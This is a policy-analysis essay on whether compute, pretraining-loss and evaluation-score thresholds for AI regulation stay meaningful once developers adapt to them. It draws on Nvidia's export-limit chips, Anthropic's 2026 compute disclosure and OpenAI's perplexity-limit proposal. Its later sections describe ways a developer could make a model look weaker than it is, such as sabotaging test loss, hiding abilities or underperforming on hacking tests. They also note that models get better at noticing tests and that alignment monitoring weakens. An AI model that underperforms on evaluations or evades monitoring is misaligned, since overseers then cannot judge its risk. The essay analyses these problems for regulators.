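Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, more training compute still usually means more capability. The relationship is much weaker across years and developers, and it has changed a lot since governments wrote thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations into their rules. Ordinary commercial reasons can explain most of that change. It is harder to tell how much legal duties add, because many steps a developer might take to stay under a threshold also save it money.

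### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for compute triggers. They connect scaling laws to risk by arguing that a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and that more people will rely on it, so more is at stake if it fails. They also point to practical advantages that attract lawmakers. A developer can estimate compute in advance, so a regulator can act before the model exists, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

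Heim and Koessler accept that capability evaluations and effective compute track risk better. But both are much harder to measure, and evaluations require an existing model. California wrote similar preferences into its law. The statute, in the copy on Counsel Stack, requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it when the department recommends changes to the definitions. The department must carry out this review every year, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Few measures other than compute would do well on all these criteria, even if they tracked risk better.

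Heim and Koessler want to use training compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. The developer should be able to drop any initial precautions that prove unnecessary.

This makes it fairly harmless for a safe model to cross the trigger, since its developer does some extra testing and the regulator takes no further action. But a dangerous model below the trigger may never be examined closely enough to reveal the error. Developers who adapt to the trigger mostly cause this second, more serious kind of error, because they have a reason to get a capable model under the trigger and no reason to push a weak one over it.

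### Hooker's objections and Cohere's warning

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that even the modest use of compute rests on a relationship that changes too fast. Sara Hooker then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. She writes that cleaner data and better fine-tuning can replace much of the compute used in training, and that training compute excludes the computation a model does while answering. No government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. Citing Goodhart's law, she also expected developers to exploit the many details the rules left open about how to count compute. She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures.

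Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters, but no law uses parameter count as its trigger. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the difference in compute is about fivefold. It is still impressive to beat a model within a year using a fifth of the compute, and a reduction that large would be enough to take a model from well above a trigger to well below it.

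Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published the same month, warns that compute triggers could encourage developers to game the number instead of addressing risks. It relies heavily on Hooker's essay, so the two are not independent. Cohere is also a developer, and some of the small models that the paper says outperform larger ones are its own. Its commercial interest is mixed. As a seller of small models, Cohere gains if customers believe that size matters less, but arguing that models under the trigger can be just as capable also invites scrutiny of its own products. The warning was also a prediction. According to Hooker, no model then in use had reached the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order, so no one could yet observe how developers behaved around that figure.

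Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the trigger's purpose as a first filter, which can be crude if a better test follows. They also think compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts its training compute will generally get a weaker model, which poses less risk. As they say, this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but a developer can change its algorithm. In the worked example, the developer got under the trigger without losing capability by spending more on better methods. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as gradual technical progress, not circumvention. That describes the industry as a whole fairly well, but it doesn't establish what one company will do when its next model is set to slightly exceed the trigger.

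They do agree with Hooker that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms make the models below it more capable, or raise it because growing budgets bring more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. If a regulator raises it to keep the list short, the models left unexamined will be more capable each year, even if no developer tries to avoid the threshold.

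### How developers get more capability from the same counted compute

Better algorithms and better data are the most familiar ways to get more capability from the same compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that test accuracy rises with compute but that newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, beat older ones that used the same amount. Developers would look for such improvements under any rules, because computing is one of their largest costs. They can use an improvement to get a better model with the same compute, or an equally capable model with less. Competition normally favours the better model, but a trigger gives developers an extra reason to use less compute if their next run would otherwise land just above it, though not if they are planning a run ten times larger.

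Past data rarely separate the effect of extra training compute from the effect of better methods. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares training compute with the length of the tasks that models could complete, and acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects because compute and methods improved together. One of its examples, Qwen2 72B, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks.

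In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers do this regardless of regulation because small models are cheaper to run. How much of the compute is counted depends on the rule. The model in the earlier example has 400 billion parameters and took 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Suppose it writes 2 trillion tokens of practice material. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the practice material, which takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

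The small model's official compute figure is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only its own training counts, and 4 × 10²⁴ if the synthetic data is included, as it is in the European count. Adding the large model's training would bring the total to 10²⁶. Tying duties to training compute therefore makes distillation more attractive, especially for a company that can distill a model someone else trained. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but stronger than other models with the same official figure.

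Post-training is a bigger problem now than when Heim and Koessler wrote. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to the compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers would have made the later shift to reinforcement learning even if no duties had depended on compute, because it worked well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

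Whether a compute threshold adds to the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning depends on which operations it counts. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's method does not add the two together, so the developer stays below a 10²⁶ threshold. California does add them, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. Moving operations from one phase to the other doesn't change California's total, so the developer gains from it only if those operations improve the model more in the new phase.

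Developers can also let a model do more computation while it is working, by having it reason at greater length or make many attempts and keep the best. Customers pay for this when it gives better answers, so it would spread anyway. But training compute totals leave it out, which gives a developer near a regulatory threshold another reason to prefer it. The extra computation must be repeated with every use, which soon adds up for a popular chatbot but barely matters for a few difficult and valuable tasks. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens on each of a hundred attempts uses about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and could do this 250 million times before the total reached 10²⁶. The distortion is therefore likely to be largest for specialised work such as research or searching for security flaws, which is also where regulators worry most about capability.

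Tools outside the model add further ability. A developer can connect the model to a search engine, let it run code, or write software that splits a long job among several copies. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can increase capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They draw partly on 2023 work by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which covered tools, prompting and ways of choosing the best answer as well as further training. On the logarithmic scale of the developer example, that is a gain of 0.7 to 1.3 with almost no change in the official figure. Developers build tools because customers want useful products, and a trigger probably adds little to that incentive. Outsiders also build tools for models already on sale, so a model can become more capable after its developer has reported everything correctly.

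The remaining way is to change which operations are counted. A trigger makes the most difference here, because without one a developer has little reason to care about the official total. For example, a common technique saves memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. This raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, without making the model better. A run that comes to 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula then takes 1.07 × 10²⁶ on the hardware, and a developer that can choose how to count will choose the lower figure.

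Numerical precision is another example. California's threshold counts integer and floating-point operations but treats an 8-bit operation the same as a more precise 16-bit one, although the 16-bit operation costs more and can improve the model slightly more.

Heim and Koessler did not think such details were critical, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a discrepancy of a third delays a developer from reaching a threshold by only two and a half months. This is a good argument if the industry's models quickly pass each threshold, but it is less convincing if companies have found ways to stay near or below one.

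More ambitious rules would depend more on how companies classify their computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by purpose, so that outsiders could check whether they had moved it away from making models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to mislabel work. They think extra auditing could keep the error around 6 per cent.

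### Anthropic's 2026 models

Training compute looked like a considerably worse indicator of capability after 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) presented the figures as a challenge to the usual measures of AI progress.

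*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter, says the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. So Anthropic did not get under 10²⁶ by leaving out post-training. California's definition also counts post-training, and under it, models that led the field in capability were not "frontier models". Many of them may still have exceeded the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

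Outsiders had already measured efficiency gains large enough to account for this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a capability index to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score fell roughly sixfold each year. The index could detect this change because it assumes nothing about how capability depends on compute.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about fifteen months. Over the three years from October 2023, when Biden's executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, that requirement falls by a factor of 216, or by 27 if the true rate is threefold. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ therefore corresponds to far greater capability than it did in 2023.

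The sixfold figure is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, argues for a rate ten times higher. A commenter replied that the result came mostly from including models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people believe made up for inefficient methods with huge compute. If so, the estimate reflects how much developers differ in efficiency at a given moment, as well as how fast the best of them improve. Those differences will lead a regulator who relies on compute alone to misjudge individual companies, even with an up-to-date curve.

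Kaplan's disclosure also matters for estimates like that of Ho and colleagues, because researchers often have to use public guesses about training compute. Suppose those guesses were twice the true figure for recent models but correct for models from two years earlier. A measured 36-fold gain over the two years would really have been 72-fold, or about 8.5-fold a year.

But could the trigger itself have kept Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ operations? The company could have afforded larger runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, the run costs about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending.

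Cost savings are still enough to explain why a company with many customers prefers a smaller model improved by other means, whether or not any law mentions compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so every parameter the company removes saves money on every answer. Training takes about six, so running a model has used more computation than training it once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for customers as it saw in training.

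The legal incentive was also weak. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers that reach only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Anthropic's revenue is far above the level at which the heavier duties begin. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10²⁶, the law still covers the company, and keeping other models below the threshold only saves some paperwork on each. Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one model did exceed it.

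A company avoiding a trigger would also probably stop just short of it. The post by backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, which looks more like a company choosing its preferred size than one trying to stay just below a threshold. The evidence is thin because Anthropic gave an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, so a few models could still be just below 10²⁶. Statistical tests for bunching need the individual figures.

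So the relationship changed, but the disclosure is poor evidence that regulation changed it. The incentive could become stronger. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. That was too late to affect most of the models released in 2026, but companies will have it in mind when they plan their 2027 models.

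The episode also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. In the comments on the same LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, working backwards from prices and profit margins with assumptions about hardware. To fit the disclosure, he had to revise his views on the models' size, the arithmetic precision and how efficiently the chips ran. A chip supplier with access to usage records could estimate compute much more accurately, but most estimates that regulators and researchers read come from people who, like Nesov, lack those records.

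backslashN thinks the worst consequence is for proposed international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let companies publish better algorithms on the theory that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov is less alarmed. He thinks Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶, and that new methods might now match the earliest of them with a third of that. He thinks inspectors could still watch the clusters that matter, but would have to lower the size threshold for inspection.

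### Chips that Nvidia designed for an export limit

The closest case of a company visibly adapting to a compute trigger involves chip exports. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. The main limit covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the limit covered it.

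Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing score, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 the company sold a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100, called the H800.

The department replied on 17 October 2023 by dropping the condition on links. The revised limits covered any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, and weaker chips with a high density of processing per square millimetre, so that a company could not avoid the limits by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was 1.3 per cent below a limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the limits would have covered a chip with that score.

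| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Covered by the 2022 limits? | Covered by the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower links made large training runs harder, but Chinese developers could still build strong models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers worked hard to hide the communication delays. In the H20, Nvidia greatly reduced the raw processing power that the new rule measured but kept memory that was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and this time the requirement referred to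 memory and link speeds.

The rule's effect is unusually easy to identify here because Nvidia sold two products at the same time, the A100 where the limits did not apply and the A800 where they did. The difference between them was Nvidia's response to the rule. Anthropic has no second market in which it trains models free of any compute trigger, so no one can make the same comparison for Claude.

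Nvidia also had much more to lose than a developer does under California's law. China had supplied roughly a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre revenue, and it could not sell chips over the limit there without a licence. A developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations as precisely as Nvidia can set the speed of a link, but crossing 10²⁶ in California only requires it to publish some documents. Nvidia's response is therefore a poor guide to how developers respond to today's state laws, and a better guide to how they might respond to a trigger that could delay or block a release.

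## Would a limit on pretraining loss change what the loss tells us?

Pretraining loss avoids the main weakness of training compute. A developer that stays under a compute trigger by improving its methods still gets a model that predicts text better, so the loss falls even if compute does not rise. In the worked example, the regulator saw only compute (*k*) and missed efficiency (*e*), but loss would have reflected both. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who preferred loss to compute for this reason.

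On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Within two weeks, critics and a rival company had described how developers would adapt to such a limit, although nobody had yet written one. Some of their objections are about flaws that loss already has as a measure. Only the objections that a limit would create new flaws are instances of the Lucas critique.

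### From probabilities to log-perplexity

OpenAI reports its loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token piece of code probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.05, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the log-perplexity is 0.82.

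Most of that total comes from the one token that was hard to predict. If the model doubled its probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.2, the average would fall to 0.64. If it instead raised its probability for the easiest token to 1, the average would fall by only about 0.01. Once a model has learned the routine parts of a text, further improvement has to come from the difficult parts, which is one reason to think small changes in loss can matter.

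A low loss does not guarantee correct answers, even when nobody has a reason to manipulate it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that selecting the model with the lower perplexity sometimes means selecting the less accurate one. Suppose one model answers eight out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly but is always 99 per cent confident. Its average loss is 0.93, because its two confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Another model that gets only seven right but is always 70 per cent confident has a lower loss of 0.61.

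### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. This is equivalent to learning to compress the data, because a good predictor can give short codes to the tokens it expects. Pachocki thinks the many other techniques that developers use mainly harness what the model learned this way. He therefore wants developers to track loss and compare their results, and he published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

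The figures cover 13 base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but not post-training, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o scored about 0.904. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. At 0.904 a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and at 0.69 about 50 per cent. (The typical value here is the geometric mean.)

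He also expects current alignment checks to work less well in that range, and models to get better at noticing tests. This is why he wants common limits, which would stay in place until researchers reached a specific milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The limits would use "perplexity and other measurements", but he left the numbers and the other measurements open.

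*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named. Debate focused mainly on two of them, the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress outside pretraining.

A loss figure is also not tied to tests that a developer could act on. A developer can learn which safeguards are needed from a test of hacking ability, but not from a loss of 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

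The remaining weakness is that no one knows how low loss can go. Even a perfect reader could not predict all of a text, so the loss cannot reach zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would remove a fifteenth of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth. Equal drops on the chart may therefore reflect very unequal gains in ability. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are not much troubled by these last two weaknesses, because they affect when a limit should begin and the group thinks it should begin now.

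### The bend in OpenAI's curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with their colleague Tom Cunningham to fit two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take nine and a half years at the earlier rate and about sixteen months at the recent one.

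The recent rate is based on a few models from one company, and Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret it. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI acknowledges the amount of test code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement may have produced the shape of the curve. Ord has also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against this. He measured the loss of downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and his main result hardly depended on which he used.

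The acceleration could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from that time in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and extending it to predict when models will reach 0.69 will probably give a date that is too early.

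The bend matters for the Lucas critique because two capability indices show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December, which offers the hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the reason, the relationship between loss and measured capability seems to have shifted during 2026 with no limit in place. A regulator who saw a similar shift after introducing a limit could easily blame the limit for a change that would have happened anyway.

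### Companies that split text differently

A company's loss also depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) noted on the day of the proposal that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token then covers less text and is easier to predict, which lowers the average loss per token.

The difference can decide whether a model breaks a limit. Suppose two companies' models are equally good at predicting a passage of code, and the negative logarithms add up to 90 for each. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 130, the first model has a loss of 0.90 and the second has a loss of 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window.

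A regulator can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment would not be hard, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies. Davidmanheim did not dispute that the problem could be solved, but complained that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair to them.

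The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. The chart could therefore understate the pretraining progress between those models.

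A developer chooses a tokenizer mostly for cost and quality when there is no limit on loss. Under a limit on loss per token, it would also have a reason to use longer tokens, which raise its reported loss without making the model weaker. Measuring loss per character removes that incentive, so better measurement solves the problem in this case.

### Making a strong model look weak

Developers normally want to show that their models are strong. A limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look weaker, because a model with a higher loss would be further from the limit.

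In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely find an easy way to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that the loss of a pretrained model is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could do it trivially if it set out to sabotage the result on a known set of text. A company that simply trains the best model it can is therefore unlikely to get a misleadingly high loss by accident, though it could probably get one if it wanted to.

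Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. The negative logarithm has no upper limit, so a few terrible predictions can outweigh thousands of good ones. An inspector would notice a missing letter at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler versions exist.

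They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. If the loss drops sharply after a little extra training on ordinary text, the first score probably understated the model's ability by a lot. Like the audits in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, these checks would make a false figure harder to produce.

Auditors would find it harder to handle changes that have a legitimate purpose. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words within a passage. It might add data that makes the model more useful but worse at predicting the test text. Researchers have good reasons to try these changes even without a limit, and each can change the loss without an equal change in ability. A limit would make the changes that raise the loss more attractive. The company would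 not have to lie, and Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming.

### What loss already misses

Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve, in the article that also disclosed how little compute the company's 2026 models had used. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

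According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, the drawbacks are that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that a company can move the number by changing its training set-up or the format of the test, and that a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

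| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores span 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, as oaoage reports.

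Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which was a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, pretraining alone would have had to lower loss by about 0.06 to produce the 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 a year at the time, so this would have taken nearly three years. The estimate is weak because it rests on one pair of models, which also had different post-training. But it agrees with the longer record. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the models improved enormously.

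None of this is an example of the Lucas critique, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models when no one was proposing to limit loss, and they used more reinforcement learning because it worked. Loss was a poor guide to the finished models because it measures only one stage of training. A regulator could deal with that by adding a measure of the finished model, or by re-estimating the relationship between loss and capability each year, as long as developers kept dividing their effort between the stages for the same reasons as before.

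### What a limit would add

Kaplan predicts, as a third drawback, that a company that cannot use further improvements in pretraining will put more of its chips and staff into post-training. A given loss will then correspond to a more capable model than the old data suggest.

Suppose, in another example with invented numbers, that a company has 100 units of computing for its next model. Using *x* units for pretraining adds 2√*x* points to the model's capability score, and using *x* units for post-training does the same. The company gains the most points by using 50 units for each, which adds 14.1 + 14.1 = 28.3 points after rounding. Now suppose a limit on loss allows only 20 units of pretraining.

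A regulator who expects post-training to stay at 50 units will predict 8.9 + 14.1 = 23.1 points. But the company moves its 30 spare units to post-training, which gives 8.9 + 17.9 = 26.8. The limit lowers capability by 1.5 points instead of the expected 5.2. The regulator's estimate of this model's capability is 3.7 points too low, even though the company reported its loss correctly.

The error depends on whether the company can move its resources. If a shortage of good tasks or skilled staff already kept its post-training from using more chips, the 30 units would lie idle or go elsewhere, and the old relationship would hold. But the leading developers use similar chips for both stages, so some shift seems very likely. Kaplan worries about both the size of the shift and where it would lead. Lorica describes Kaplan's concern as companies trying to get more out of reinforcement learning even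 though it has its own alignment problems.

Ivanov provides the best available estimate of what would happen without any shift. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He adjusted their losses for differences in tokenizers and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued with loss held constant (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent).

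If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says it may not apply, especially once a limit makes post-training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve a model. This is Lucas's objection, because the 6.9 points a year is a reduced-form estimate from a period when developers could improve both stages and divided their effort accordingly. A company that moved chips into post-training would probably exceed it.

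There are also reasons to expect a smaller figure. Larsen and colleagues do not know how far post-training can go without better base models. Open-weight developers may also have learned from the outputs of stronger closed models, and applying the same limit to every company would slow growth in the supply of such models. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then help build still more capable models despite the limit.

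### Improvements that companies save for later

A company under a limit could keep looking for better pretraining methods even though it could not yet use them fully. Stein-Perlman and Kaplan both raise this problem, and Larsen and colleagues call the result an "overhang", meaning progress that researchers have made but not used.

Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. After a year at the limit, a company could train another model with the same loss using a sixth of the compute. If the limit then ended, the company could return to its old budget and train a model with six times the effective compute, without any further research. Its reported loss would have stayed the same all year while it learned to train better models, so a steady loss would no longer be a sign that a company had stopped learning. Someone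 could also steal the new methods and use them in a country or company that had not agreed to the limit.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal. They think it would still slow development, and that unused progress building up would do net harm only if the later burst outweighed the time gained. Developers may also lift the limit gradually, or never. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and hope companies would amend the standard as problems appeared. They would want a reasonable outside body to apply the limit, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. They would be much more enthusiastic if the limit also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

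Stein-Perlman prefers limiting companies' computing directly or making them wait before using new models. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of reserve. A company that has to move chips away from improving its models can move them back later, and one that has to delay using a model still has the model.

As with a compute trigger, companies that expect a limit may adapt before it begins. A company that expects to report its loss on a common set of text, for example, has a reason to lobby over which text is chosen. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are useful partly because most of the models in them were trained before anyone had publicly proposed such a limit. The two companies' curves cannot be compared directly, because each company tested its models on its own code. As oaoage reports from Kaplan's article, only their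 slopes are comparable.

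## Do test scores keep their meaning when consequences follow from them?

Capability evaluations test the finished model, so their scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning and tools, which are the main things pretraining loss misses. But a score also depends on how the developer prepared for the test and how hard the testers tried, and developers make both choices knowing who will read the result. Consequences can bias scores in either direction, because developers have an incentive to score high to attract customers and to score low when a rule attaches duties to dangerous abilities.

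### Two developers with the same ability

The same skill can be valuable and dangerous. A model that is good at finding mistakes in software helps programmers fix them and criminals exploit them. The model's developer may want it to score high on the coding test used in advertising and low on the hacking test that determines which safeguards the developer must build, although the two tests measure much the same skill.

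Suppose a test has 100 problems, and two developers have equally capable models. On any problem it has not practised, each model has a 40 per cent chance of success per attempt. The attempts are independent, and there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. With two attempts at each problem, either model would solve 64 on average, so we can treat 64 as the true ability of both.

The first developer wants a high score. It trains its model on material that closely resembles 20 of the problems, which raises the chance of solving each of those to 90 per cent per attempt. It also allows two attempts at every problem, so its model scores 80 × 0.64 + 20 × 0.99, or 71. The second developer does no such training, allows one attempt and reports 40. Both can describe their methods truthfully. If safeguards become compulsory at 60, only the first developer has to build them.

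Suppose the regulator has learned from advertised scores that developers tend to exaggerate, and takes a tenth off every result. The first score falls to 64, which is correct. The second falls to 36, which is further from the truth than before. To correct a score, the regulator has to know whether the developer wanted it higher or lower and how far the developer could move it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

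The best-documented upward pressure on scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. No law imposes duties based on these ratings, but they have greatly influenced the industry and its press coverage.

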